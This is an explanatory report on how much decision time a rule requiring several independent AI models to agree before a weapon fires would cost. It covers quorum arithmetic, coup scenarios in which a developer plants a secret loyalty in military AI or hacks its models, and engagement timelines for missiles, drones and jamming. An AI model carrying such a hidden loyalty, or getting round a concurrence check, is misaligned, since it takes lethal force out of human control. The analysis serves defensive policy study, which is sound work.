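# How much time it costs to require several AI models to agree before a weapon fires

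## What it means to require several AI models to agree before firing

A concurrence rule requires a stated number of separate AI models to agree before a weapon may engage a target. It is meant to prevent any single model, or anyone who secretly controls one, from opening fire alone. The rule adds time because every extra model has to receive the data, compute an answer and return it. In missile defence, counter-drone defence and electronic warfare (jamming and deceiving an enemy's radars and radio links), there may be very few seconds to spare.

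Weapons that can fire by themselves have existed for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, lists several in a 2026 policy paper: the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot missile batteries, and loitering munitions of the Harpy class, which circle until they find a target. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), the most cited definition comes from a US Department of Defense directive and covers systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Aegis and Patriot follow explicit if-then rules, so engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. Developers train newer models on data, and nobody can reliably predict what such a model will do in conditions unlike its training. The concurrence rule is a proposal mainly for these trained models.

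### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is the sequence from detecting an object to firing on it and checking the result. As an illustration with round numbers, suppose a small attack drone is flying at 50 metres a second towards an airbase guarded by a battery of short-range missiles. If radar first detects the drone 5 kilometres from the base, the drone will arrive 100 seconds later.

To detect the drone, the radar has to separate its echo from those of birds, rain and the ground. A computer then tracks it by joining the echoes from successive sweeps into a path, with a speed and a heading. Next, the battery must identify the object, which may mean comparing its radar return and camera image with known types, sending the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and checking the list of the base's own flights. The battery then decides whether to fire or hold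 and, if several drones are coming, which one to fire at first. If it launches a missile, the missile flies to the point where the two paths should cross, while the drone keeps getting closer. The sensors then assess the result. If the drone is still flying, the battery returns to the decision and tries again, provided there is time.

Requiring several AI models to agree delays the decision to fire, or the identification of the object if that is what the models are voting on. The delay has to fit within the seconds left for deciding after allowing for sensing, launch and interceptor flight. A vote that ends too late for any shot is an obvious failure, but one that leaves time for only a single shot also weakens the defence, though less obviously.

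### Quorum and veto

The quorum is the number of models that must agree to authorise fire, written as k of n, where n is the total number of models. Under a quorum of 2 of 3, any two of the three models can authorise fire. An attacker who wants an unauthorised shot must control k models. An attacker who wants to prevent a legitimate shot must corrupt or silence n − k + 1 models, which leaves only k − 1 to approve it. The counts below follow from these two formulas.

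| Quorum | Models an attacker must control to fire | Models an attacker must corrupt or silence to block fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Adding models does not by itself make a weapon safer. A quorum of 1 of 3 gives an attacker three ways to fire the weapon, compared with one for a single-model weapon. Raising the quorum from 2 of 3 to 3 of 3 makes unauthorised fire harder, but it also makes sabotage easier because disabling any one model stops the weapon from firing, which matters a great deal to a defender facing an incoming missile.

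A veto is the power of one participant to stop an engagement alone. Under unanimity, every model has a veto. Designers can also combine a vote with a veto, for instance by requiring two of three models to approve while letting a separate program with the positions of friendly aircraft block the shot. They must also choose a timeout default, which is what the system does when a model crashes or answers late. If the default is to hold fire, a model that doesn't answer under unanimity in effect vetoes the shot. If the default is to fire, an attacker who can jam the link between the models can make the weapon fire without controlling any of them.

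The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that a machine able to refuse an order would hold an ultimate power of decision, which no state would give up to a computer. A veto under a concurrence rule is narrower, because the state writes the rule beforehand and could let a commander override it. But letting one person override the veto reopens the gap that the rule is meant to close. Requiring several people to agree to the override avoids this but takes longer.

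### What agreement between models does not replace

Debates about autonomous weapons are mostly about human approval, which is a separate issue from whether several models must agree. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, describe people "in the loop", who must approve or veto every significant action, people "on the loop", who watch and step in if they choose, and people "near the loop", whose involvement varies while the machines work within a set niche. Any of these arrangements can be used with one model or several, so a weapon could require approval from two models and no person, or from one model and a person.

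Annett and Giordano think a final human veto comes too late, because by then algorithms have already positioned forces and prioritised targets, and the person chooses from what is left. Their objection also applies to votes among models. If a single program selects and labels the objects that three untampered models receive, all three can agree on a bad target.

Human approval also takes time. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Its proposal includes waivers for commanders and exempts time-critical defensive systems, for which delay is most dangerous.

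Requiring several models to agree is different from requiring several sensors to agree. If a radar and an infrared camera both register an object at the same place, there is better evidence that something is there, but neither reading settles whether to shoot at it. If one model processes the data from both sensors, whoever corrupts that model still controls the weapon, so a designer worried about software tampering wants more models. But when three models all depend on one radar, a decoy that fools the radar may fool all three, so protecting against decoys calls for more sensors.

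### Which models would vote

"Three AIs must agree" could describe very different arrangements. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that people should say which system they mean.

The smallest models likely to be given a vote are classifiers, which take an image or a radar return and output a label, usually with a score for how well the label fits. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, used neural networks of this sort to recognise and classify targets in large volumes of battlefield data, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025).

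Threat-ranking software helps with the decision itself. Armed forces have used decision-support programs since the 1970s, and the first ones were built on intricate decision trees. Wood and colleagues describe how such programs generate and rank possible courses of action. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a system that combines intercepted communications, satellite pictures and social media posts, then gives analysts a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and an estimate of collateral damage. An air-defence equivalent would rank incoming objects by how soon they will arrive and what they are likely to hit.

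Large language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, are general-purpose systems. Suppliers advertise them to armed forces for briefings, draft reports and explanations, though Americans for Responsible Innovation cites press reports that US forces used Claude inside the Maven system during operations against Iran. A language model could in principle compare an order with the written rules of engagement, which a classifier cannot do, but it is also likely to be the slowest model to vote.

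A classifier, a ranking program and a language model perform different tasks, so a majority among them means little. Under a quorum of 2 of 3, the ranking program and the language model could outvote a classifier that has labelled the object a friendly helicopter. Each model therefore needs a veto, unless they all perform the same task, in which case a majority quorum makes sense.

Separately built models can also make the same mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly on Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. If three firms all trained their models on the Houston pictures, the models would probably fail in many of the same places, and even confident agreement among all three would add little to the output of one.

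### Why anyone proposes it

The case for the rule comes from work on coups, above all *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Someone who wants to seize a country by force today has to win over soldiers, who may refuse. If machines replace the soldiers, whoever controls the machines has nobody to win over. A small force can be enough. In one of Forethought's historical examples, the 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin), 60 troops deposed the president.

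Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Designers could build the systems to obey one leader. A developer could plant a secret loyalty, so that the systems pass their tests and later take orders from somebody outside the chain of command. An intruder could hack many systems at once, which is easier if they share vulnerabilities. Or someone could secretly build a new robot force from scratch. Requiring several models to agree helps most against a planted loyalty or a hack that reaches only one of the models. It does little if every model is trained to obey the head of state, and it does nothing to stop a secret army, because the builder would leave the requirement out.

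Forethought's recommendations come close to a concurrence rule but don't amount to one. In its summary, Forethought calls on governments to buy military AI from multiple providers and to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. In the full text, it adds that orders should pass through several officials or need the approval of several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. It also recommends having enough providers that one of them could subvert its own systems without making a coup possible. This would fail if all the providers relied on AI from the same project, so Forethought says different AI projects should supply the systems used to design and to pilot the weapons.

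Forethought never asks that models agree before a weapon fires. Its proposals require people to approve orders and changes of objective, not individual shots.

A force might have 900 armed drones, 300 from each of three providers (these numbers are again illustrative, and not Forethought's). Without a concurrence rule, if one provider has planted a loyalty in its model, its 300 drones are available for a coup. If two of the three providers' models must approve every shot, the disloyal model can't fire any of the 900 drones without a second approval. Forethought observes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups, so 300 drones is a worrying number, and this is probably the best argument for going further than Forethought did. However, the concurrence rule adds a wait to every shot, which dividing the force between providers does not.

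Forethought's concern about supply also applies to this rule. Defence contractors might all build with the leading project's AI because they could not otherwise compete, and that AI could pass a hidden loyalty into everything they make. One party would then control all three models, even though they came from different companies.

### Whether any weapon works this way

The Pentagon awarded contracts to several makers of language models in 2025, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and cleared eight firms for its classified networks in 2026, according to an analysis from Fudan University. The stated aim was to avoid "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one seller. Being able to swap one model for another does not mean that both must approve before a weapon fires. It may even work against such a rule, because the government can replace a model that repeatedly withholds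 approval. The Center reports that when Anthropic refused to lift safeguards against using its model Claude to power fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered Claude removed from all military systems.

No weapon known to be in service appears to require agreement between independently built AI models. The public record is thin, though, and a fuller search might find one. Wood and colleagues point out that armed forces classify much of the information about their systems or publish only part of it, so the lack of a public example is weak evidence that none exists.

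The closest written proposal to requiring several models to agree is a clause in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes building legal limits into autonomous systems. Under the clause, a commander and a legal officer each have a separately administered software interlock, and both interlocks must return "allow" before a designated class of engagement goes ahead. The two verdicts represent the authority of two offices, and the clause does not require models from different developers. Osborn (2025), in *Technical paradox army uses AI enabled agents to improve AI reliability*, reported that the US Army is experimenting with algorithms that monitor and verify the decisions of other AI alongside people. This experiment is far from a rule that prevents a weapon from firing until enough models agree.

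There is no fielded example to time, so anyone estimating the delay has to work from the length of real engagements and the response times of models. The first question is how many threats would get through before the models responded, compared with how many mistaken shots the agreement rule would prevent. The second is whether armed forces would keep the rule in a contest with a rival that had no such rule.

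## How many seconds an engagement leaves for a decision

A defence has to stop an attacking missile or drone before it reaches its target. The slack is the number of seconds left for deciding after subtracting the time needed for sensing, launch and interceptor flight. The models can rarely use all of it to vote, because identifying the object and getting any human approval must happen in the same seconds.

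### Working out the slack

Suppose a threat flies straight at a ship or base at speed v, and the defenders' sensors first detect it at range R. The defenders want to hit it no closer than some distance r, because the wreckage of a fast missile keeps going and can still do damage. The threat reaches that distance (R − r)/v seconds after detection. An interceptor with an average speed of u takes r/u seconds to get there, so it has to leave that much earlier. If tracking the threat and preparing the launch take a further s seconds, the slack is:

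S = (R − r)/v − r/u − s

S is the longest the defenders can deliberate and still get one shot. If S is negative, even an instant decision would be too late.

The formula is only a rough guide, because real missiles weave and change speed, interceptors need a moment to accelerate, and a missile crossing in front of one ship on its way to another follows a different geometry. But it does show that each extra second of preparation removes exactly one second of slack, while an extra kilometre of detection range adds more than three seconds against a slow missile and barely one against a fast one.

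### A missile skimming the sea

Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until late. The engineering site RF Essentials writes the radar horizon as the sum of two square roots, one for the height of the radar and one for the height of the target. Each is √(2 × Earth's radius × 4/3 × height). The factor of 4/3 allows for the atmosphere, which bends radar waves slightly downwards, and RF Cafe's *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, reprinted from a US Navy handbook, describes it as common practice. With heights in metres and the range in kilometres, the sum becomes:

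R ≈ 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A ship's radar 20 metres up can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres away. Suppose, for illustration, that the ship has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres out, that its interceptors average 800 metres a second, and that tracking and launch preparation take 8 seconds. A subsonic missile at 300 metres a second needs 85.5 seconds to reach the 2-kilometre line. The interceptor's flight takes 2.5 of those seconds and preparation takes 8, which leaves about 75 seconds for a decision. A supersonic missile at 850 metres a second reaches the line in 30.2 seconds, which leaves about 20 seconds after the same deductions.

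Twenty seconds is probably generous. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) describe the thinking behind the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which they helped develop. They put the effective horizon at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres), because of the antenna's height and the way radar energy travels over water. The supersonic missile in their example covers half a nautical mile a second, so it hits the ship 20 seconds after it appears. They estimate that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, and conclude that a person cannot be in the loop. With their horizon and speed, and the other assumptions unchanged, the formula gives a slack of about 7 seconds.

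The 8 seconds allowed for preparation could also be too few. A rotating radar looks at any one spot only once every several seconds, and a fast missile travels far before the system has enough detections to confirm its track. To reduce this delay, Prengaman and colleagues hand doubtful tracks to a fire-control radar that measures much more often. Weather can also interfere with detection. During one of their trials at sea, a layer of air near the surface trapped the radar beam and carried it far over the horizon, and echoes from several hundred miles away filled the display with false detections close to the ship.

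Requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm the missile also uses up time. The constant in the Navy's horizon formula drops from 1.23 for radar to 1.06 for a true line of sight, because visible light bends less than radar waves. An optical camera at the same height as the radar would first detect the missile at about 23.9 kilometres instead of 27.6. Waiting for the camera would cut the slack against the supersonic missile from 20 seconds to 15 before any model started computing.

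Raising the radar adds more warning time than anything else. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres could in theory see the same missile from about 235 kilometres, more than four and a half minutes before impact at 850 metres a second. Time is still short even with early warning, because a fleet has more to do than a single ship. *Battle Group Operations* (Phillips, 1981) describes a missile that flies at three times the speed of sound and reaches a group of ships about 3 minutes after they detect it 100 nautical miles away. In that time the group has to choose which ship should fire, send it the order, and complete the engagement, including a second launch if the first shot misses.

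Phillips adds that a group might have to coordinate several dozen of these sequences at once. A concurrence rule would add a step to each. With enough computers, models can in principle vote on many missiles in parallel, which a handful of officers cannot do.

### The second shot goes first

The slack is the longest a defender can wait and still fire once. A much shorter wait leaves too little time for a second shot if the first misses.

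If nobody deliberates about the supersonic missile in the illustration, the ship launches an interceptor 8 seconds after detection, when the missile is 20.8 kilometres away. The two approach each other at a combined 1,650 metres a second and meet 10.1 kilometres from the ship. Each second of delay before launch brings the meeting point about 410 metres closer to the ship, or about 220 metres for the subsonic missile. This distance is uv/(u + v) for each second of delay, where u and v are the speeds of the interceptor and the missile.

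If the interceptor misses, the ship takes 2 seconds to detect the miss and then fires again without any new preparation. With no deliberation, the second interceptor meets the missile at about 4.1 kilometres, outside the 2-kilometre limit. If the models must agree before each shot, every second added to each of the two votes brings that meeting point about 610 metres closer. The ship loses its second shot if each vote takes more than about 3.4 seconds.

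Repeating the calculation for further shots gives these limits:

| Shots the ship can fire | Longest delay before each shot, missile at 300 m/s | Longest delay before each shot, missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 s | 20 s |
| 2 | 29 s | 3.4 s |
| 3 | 14 s | not possible |
| 4 | 7 s | not possible |

A 5-second vote would leave the ship time for four shots at the subsonic missile, but only one at the supersonic missile. With the shorter horizon that Prengaman and colleagues use, the ship would not get a second shot at the supersonic missile even without a vote.

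The value of the second shot depends on how reliable the first one is. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, then M independent attempts stop a missile with probability 1 − (1 − P)^M. The chance of stopping all N missiles in a raid is that probability raised to the power N, because the ship has to succeed against each one. Prengaman and colleagues conclude from these two formulas that a ship typically needs to be able to engage each threat three times, with the same weapon or different ones. If P is 0.8, for example, one missile in five gets past a single shot and one in 25 gets past two. Against four missiles at once, losing the second shot cuts the ship's chance of stopping them all from about 85 per cent to 41 per cent.

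These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which overstates the second shot's chance of hitting. A missile that dodges the first interceptor by turning hard may well dodge an identical one a few seconds later. A ship that loses its second interceptor shot may still get a second attempt with its other defences, such as decoys and a close-range gun.

The ship could avoid the problem by firing two interceptors without waiting to see whether the first hits. That uses up interceptors quickly. Phillips calls it unacceptable for several systems to engage the same target, because it wastes ammunition the group may need. Alternatively, one vote could authorise both shots. Against the supersonic missile, the vote could then take about 10 seconds instead of 3.4.

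### Ballistic missiles and gliders

A ballistic missile burns its engine for a short time and coasts the rest of the way, rising far above the horizon. Defenders can see it much earlier than they can see a sea-skimmer, if they have a satellite or a forward radar pointed in the right direction.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, gives timings for Patriot crews facing Iraqi missiles. The Al Samoud flew for 3 to 4 minutes and the Al Hussein for 6 to 7. Detecting the launch took about 20 seconds. The officer in charge then took 10 to 60 seconds to confirm the launch, check where the missile would land and make sure it was hostile. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor took another 20 seconds.

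The 40 seconds at either end are fixed. If we assume another 30 seconds for the interceptor's flight and a safe distance, the officer and the models share roughly 110 seconds in the shortest case and 350 in the longest. The officer takes 10 to 60 of those seconds, so the models have at least about 50 seconds in the shortest case.

A Patriot battery cut off from outside warning has much less time. Suppose its own radar detects a missile 100 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second. If the battery must intercept the missile at least 10 kilometres away, with an interceptor that averages 1 kilometre a second, and needs 20 seconds to prepare, it has only 30 seconds left for a decision. So an attacker who destroys the warning network may shorten the time for agreement more than one who builds a faster missile.

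Intercontinental missiles take around half an hour or more to reach their targets, and the time available for a decision varies with the phase of flight. The longest phase is the midcourse, when the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, long enough for even a slow vote. The difficulty then is telling the warhead from decoys. Lamb (2026) explains in *Golden Dome* that an attacker can surround a warhead with dozens of lookalikes or hide it inside a balloon. More voting time helps little if all the models are working from the same ambiguous data. The terminal phase, after the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, lasts only about 30 seconds, but defenders will normally have been tracking the warhead for many minutes by then and could have decided in advance whether to fire.

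Hypersonic gliders are less predictable than ballistic missiles. They fly much lower, so ground radars see them later, and they can turn. Open sources contain little information about timing. In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) argue that no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows, but they don't give that time in seconds.

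In a rough example, a radar detects a glider 400 kilometres away and the defenders want to intercept it at least 20 kilometres away. If the interceptor averages 1.5 kilometres a second and preparation takes 15 seconds, the formula gives a slack of about 160 seconds against a glider travelling at 2 kilometres a second and about 100 seconds at 3. Those figures are too high if the glider can still turn towards another city, because the defenders may know early that something dangerous is coming but not know until late in its flight which battery should fire.

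### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

Boost-phase interception means destroying a long-range missile during the few minutes its engines are running, before it can release its warheads and most of its decoys. It is one of the aims of Golden Dome, the US programme for a national missile shield with interceptors in orbit. Its public timings are the best of any engagement in this section, and they leave very little time for a decision.

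The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined two North Korean missiles. Satellites would detect the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 about 45 seconds after launch, and 20 seconds later the defence would have a firing solution, an estimate of the missile's path accurate enough to launch an interceptor. The solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 accelerates faster. Satellites would detect it after 30 seconds, and the defence would have a firing solution 15 seconds later. To protect all of the continental United States, an interceptor would have to hit the Hwasong-15 within about 260 seconds of its launch and the Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds.

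Subtracting leaves 195 seconds for the first missile and 100 for the second, to cover both the decision and the interceptor's flight. The flight takes nearly all of that time, because interceptors have to start from somewhere safe, often 500 kilometres or more from where they would hit the missile, and usually chase it from behind. The study's main calculations therefore allow no time for a decision and assume that interceptors launch almost automatically. Even then, no safe position at sea or in the air would let an interceptor with a top speed of 5 kilometres a second catch a Hwasong-18 heading for Boston.

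The American Physical Society also calculated how 30 seconds of decision time would affect interception, which makes its study unusually useful for estimating the effect of a concurrence rule. Decision time in the study is close to what this report calls slack. It is the time after the first estimate of the trajectory that people or machines can spend checking whether the object is an attacking missile, another kind of rocket or a deliberate deception. Using 30 seconds this way shortens the reach of interceptors on ships or aircraft by about 120 kilometres against a Hwasong-15 and 135 kilometres against a Hwasong-18. Against the Hwasong-18, that removes the last small area from which they could protect the US West Coast.

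A defence that uses interceptors in orbit can make up for time spent deciding by adding more of them. Each interceptor is out of reach of any given launch site for most of its orbit, so the defence needs enough of them to keep at least one within reach at all times. When each has less time to fly, it covers a smaller area and more are needed. To stop one Hwasong-15, the required number rises from 400 with no decision time to 500 with 30 seconds. For one Hwasong-18 it rises from 1,600 to 3,600, and for ten launched together from 16,000 to 36,000.

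At the study's prices of roughly $20 million to $32 million for each interceptor in orbit, the extra 2,000 needed for a single Hwasong-18 would cost $40 billion to $65 billion, or well over $1 billion for each second of decision time. This estimate is rough, because the cost doesn't rise evenly and the true figure might be a tenth as high now that commercial launch prices have fallen. Still, a state building such a system would be under heavy pressure to eliminate the decision time.

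Lamb, who chaired the study, set out a slightly different sequence in 2026. He allows 30 seconds to detect the launch, 15 to compute the initial trajectory, and 30 to work out whether the rocket is an intercontinental missile and whether it is on an attack course or only a test. The interceptors then need 45 to 75 seconds to arrive. A Russian missile launched at Seattle burns its engines for about 150 seconds, so a 75-second interceptor flight would leave no time to spare. A missile fired from a submarine could need a burn of only 100 seconds to reach a US city, which would leave 25 seconds for the interceptor's flight, and Lamb considers that practically impossible.

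A vote could overlap with only one part of this sequence, the 30 seconds for identification. Lamb's conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* (2026) says that a system would usually need those 30 seconds "or more" to confirm an attack, so none of that time is spare. If three models assessed the rocket while the data were still coming in, requiring them to agree might add very little time. If they began voting only after the identification was finished, each second of voting would leave the interceptor one second less to fly.

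Lamb thinks that making such a decision in tens of seconds would require heavy automation, and that a mistake could lead to accidental nuclear war. Unlike Lamb, Gopalaswamy and Dant want Golden Dome built, but they also see no time for a person to decide each shot, so they want officials to write the rules in advance and rehearse them. Boost-phase defence therefore has some of the strongest reasons for a check on a faulty model, but hardly any time for one. The American Physical Society says better sensors and machine learning might save a few seconds, though nobody has yet quantified how many. Attackers can cancel that gain by building missiles that burn faster, and Lamb cites American designs from the 1980s with a burn time of about 60 seconds.

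### Drones, rockets and shells

The example drone at the start of this reference flew at 50 metres a second, and the radar detected it at 5 kilometres. If the base wants to destroy it at least 500 metres away, using a missile that averages 600 metres a second and takes 8 seconds to prepare, the slack is about 80 seconds. That is more than a ship has against a subsonic missile. A jet-powered drone flying at 150 metres a second and detected at the same distance leaves about 20 seconds.

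Slow drones can still give very little warning if they fly low behind trees or buildings. A small quadcopter that comes into view 300 metres away at 30 metres a second will be within 50 metres in about 8 seconds. If aiming a gun takes 3 seconds, about 5 remain for the decision. As with the sea-skimmer, the warning time is limited by line of sight, so a faster interceptor would hardly help.

When drones attack in a swarm, the defender has less time to decide about each one. This is clearest with lasers, because a laser at current power levels has to hold its beam on one drone for some seconds, as the American Physical Society notes. Gopalaswamy and Dant add that it cannot switch to another target until it has finished. Suppose ten propeller drones approach together, taking 90 seconds to fly from 5 kilometres to 500 metres, and the laser needs 5 seconds for each. Preparation takes 8 seconds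 and the beam 50, which leaves 32 seconds for ten decisions, or about 3 seconds each if the base makes them one at a time. A single drone flying at the same speed would leave about 80 seconds.

According to Lamb, unguided rockets fired at Israel from nearby travel up to 70 kilometres at about 1 kilometre a second. If the rocket flies in a straight line, the radar detects it 65 kilometres out, and an interceptor averaging 700 metres a second must hit it at least 2 kilometres away, about 50 seconds are left for a decision after 8 seconds of preparation. Under the same assumptions, a rocket fired from 10 kilometres away, averaging 500 metres a second and detected at 9 kilometres, leaves about 3 seconds.

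Mortar bombs are slower but are fired from closer range. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb fired at 45 degrees stays in the air for about 29 seconds if it lands 4 kilometres away and about 14 seconds if it lands 1 kilometre away. If detection and preparation take 8 seconds, the interceptor's flight takes 3, and the defence needs to hit the bomb 3 seconds before it lands, there are about 15 seconds of slack at 4 kilometres and none at 1 kilometre. Crews can fire more steeply, which keeps the bomb in the air longer and gives the defence a little more time.

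Protection systems on tanks and other vehicles, which shoot down incoming anti-tank weapons a few metres away, have the least time to decide. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres at 200 metres a second arrives in half a second. If the system spends 0.2 seconds detecting and aiming, and must hit the grenade 10 metres from the vehicle with a projectile moving at 100 metres a second, it has about 0.15 seconds left to decide. A person couldn't react that quickly, and several models would have to run on the vehicle itself and answer within a fraction of that time.

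### Electronic warfare

In electronic warfare, the deadline depends on whether the defender already knows the signal. Answering a familiar radar pulse takes microseconds to milliseconds, while choosing what to do about an unfamiliar signal takes seconds or longer.

Many radars send short pulses and time the echoes. The US Navy's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (NAWCWPNS, 1997) defines the pulse repetition interval as the reciprocal of the number of pulses a second, so a radar that sends 1,000 pulses a second has an interval of 1 millisecond. A jammer that answers each pulse has to finish within that interval, and usually much sooner. Radar waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, and an echo makes the journey twice, so to create a false aircraft 300 metres behind the real one, the jammer must send back a copy of the pulse 2 microseconds after receiving it.

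No group of models could vote on each pulse, because a message takes 2 microseconds to reach a computer 300 metres away and return, even if the computer answers instantly. But the models don't need to vote that often. Once they have agreed that the signal belongs to a hostile radar and that a particular jamming technique is acceptable, the hardware can repeat the technique thousands of times. The vote therefore has to finish only before the defender must start jamming.

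The receiver first has to collect enough pulses from an unfamiliar signal to measure its frequency, the length of the pulses and the pattern in which they arrive. If the signal comes from a search radar that rotates once every 5 seconds, seeing it three times takes at least 10 seconds. The crew could have minutes to respond to a search radar that has only swept over the aircraft, but a radar already guiding a missile requires an immediate response. If the missile is 20 kilometres away and averages 1 kilometre a second, it arrives in 20 seconds. If measuring the signal takes 5 seconds and the jamming needs another 5 to throw the missile off course, 10 seconds remain to choose a response. If no technique in the aircraft's library works, engineers on the ground may need hours or days to write a new one, and until then the models have no useful options to choose between.

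### Slack by threat

The table gives the slack for one engagement, before subtracting time for identification or human approval. Most figures are illustrative calculations from the assumptions above, and a different radar, interceptor or flight path could easily double or halve them.

| Threat | Slack | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 75 s, or 29 s before each shot to keep a second | Calculated |
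| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 20 s, or 3.4 s before each shot to keep a second | Calculated |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile, shorter horizon | 7 s, no second shot | Calculated from the horizon and speed given by Prengaman and colleagues |
| Short-range ballistic missile, with launch warning | 110–350 s | Calculated from timings given by Bertuccelli |
| Short-range ballistic missile, battery's own radar only | 30 s | Calculated |
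| Intercontinental missile, engines burning | None in the main design; 30 s needs far more interceptors | American Physical Society |
| Intercontinental missile, coasting in space | Probably minutes | Estimated from the 20–30 minute phase |
| Hypersonic glider | 100–160 s, less if its target is uncertain | Calculated |
| Propeller drone | 80 s alone; about 3 s each for ten facing one laser | Calculated |
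| Small quadcopter appearing at 300 m | 5 s | Calculated |
| Jet-powered drone | 20 s | Calculated |
| Unguided rocket | 3 s from 10 km; 50 s from 70 km | Calculated, partly from speeds given by Lamb |
| Mortar bomb | 0–15 s | Calculated |
| Rocket-propelled grenade fired at a vehicle | 0.15 s | Calculated |
| Known radar pulse | Microseconds to milliseconds | Calculated |
| Unfamiliar radar guiding a missile in flight | 10 s | Calculated |

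## What present systems already decide on their own

Armed forces already handle engagements that last seconds by making most of the decision beforehand. Officers enter the conditions under which a weapon may fire, and a computer checks each incoming object against them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) traces this approach in US air defence to the years just after the Second World War. The kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 prompted it, and the threat of atomic bombing sped up its development.

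Most of these systems have two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system recommends an engagement and a person must approve it. In automatic mode, it engages whatever meets the preset criteria unless a person stops it. This report calls these criteria preset engagement rules, and the US Navy calls them doctrine statements.

### Aegis

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (2020), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, divides US Navy combat systems into components that detect, control and engage. The control components identify targets and decide whether to engage them. Aegis is the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. According to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), its computers merge data from several sensors into a single track file, operators select a weapon, and the computers then calculate when to fire and where the interceptor should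 meet its target.

How much Aegis operators do depends on which of four settings the system is in. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the Aegis missile defence programme at the time, described the settings in a *Maritime Security Dialogue* interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In manual, people do everything. In semi-auto, the system suggests an action. In auto, it carries the engagement as far as the firing button and in some cases presses it. Auto special is fully automated, and crews use it only in certain situations.

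An Aegis crew sets the system's rules ahead of time, with separate rules for weapons, identification and what appears on the displays. The crew can therefore let the computer label objects automatically while keeping the decision to fire for themselves. They also control a switch that, in its non-firing position, prevents any missile from launching, whatever the rules permit. Even with the switch in the firing position, they can require a person to approve the end of each engagement.

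The captain is accountable for every weapon the ship fires, whichever setting the crew chooses. "We can't blame the algorithm for a mishap," Druggan said. A concurrence rule would complicate this, because a captain could be unable to defend the ship without the models' approval and still be accountable for the result. Navies would probably accept such a veto only if the captain could override it, even though an override creates a loophole.

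The Aegis rules are explicit, but machine learning already affects the data they are applied to. Watermolen reports that it helps the radar distinguish real threats from background noise. Druggan said his programme had used AI on terabytes of archived test data to improve the algorithms that pick out a ballistic warhead from the objects around it. A fault in this shared software could hide a missile from every voting model.

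Druggan also wants the system to be available 99.99 per cent of the time, a standard that a concurrence rule would have to meet. At 90 per cent, a ship would be without its radar for about three weeks of a six-month deployment. Aegis gets close to 99.99 per cent with backup computers that take over when others fail. These backups increase availability, but requiring a second computer to agree can reduce it.

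Suppose each of three models works 99.9 per cent of the time and they fail independently. If all three must agree, the ship cannot authorise fire for a total of about 13 hours in six months, which is 30 times what the standard allows. If any two are enough, the total falls below one minute. A designer who wants several models on a warship therefore has a good reason, apart from speed, to require a majority rather than unanimity.

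### The Ship Self-Defense System

The Ship Self-Defense System protects US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships, and its designers had to decide how much confirmation a weapon needs before it fires by itself. *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001) sets two conflicting requirements. The system must report a threatening track as early as possible, but false engagements, in which it fires on something that is not a threat, must be "many, many years" apart.

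Many surveillance systems screen out stray echoes by reporting an object only after it has appeared in roughly the right place on four of seven sweeps. If the radar turns once every 5 seconds, that takes at least 15 seconds from the first contact, which is most of the time a defender can spare against a supersonic sea-skimming missile. Accepting three contacts out of five would be faster, but it keeps false tracks rare only where there are few stray echoes.

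The designers saved time by getting more information from each contact. Two of the ship's radars can measure the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that shows how fast an object is approaching. Stray echoes that appear near each other seldom have the same closing speed, so the system can report a track after two or three contacts. One radar can do so after a single contact if the object is closing fast and will soon reach the ship.

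A system that reports a track sooner doesn't necessarily fire at it sooner. The system gives each track a quality score, which Prengaman and colleagues define as the base-10 logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind. Tracks of a kind that is false once every 24 hours, on average, score 1.38. Each extra point means false tracks are ten times rarer.

Later contacts raise the score, by an amount that depends on how easily a stray echo could have produced them. Thomas and colleagues calculate the chance of such an accident as:

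P = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

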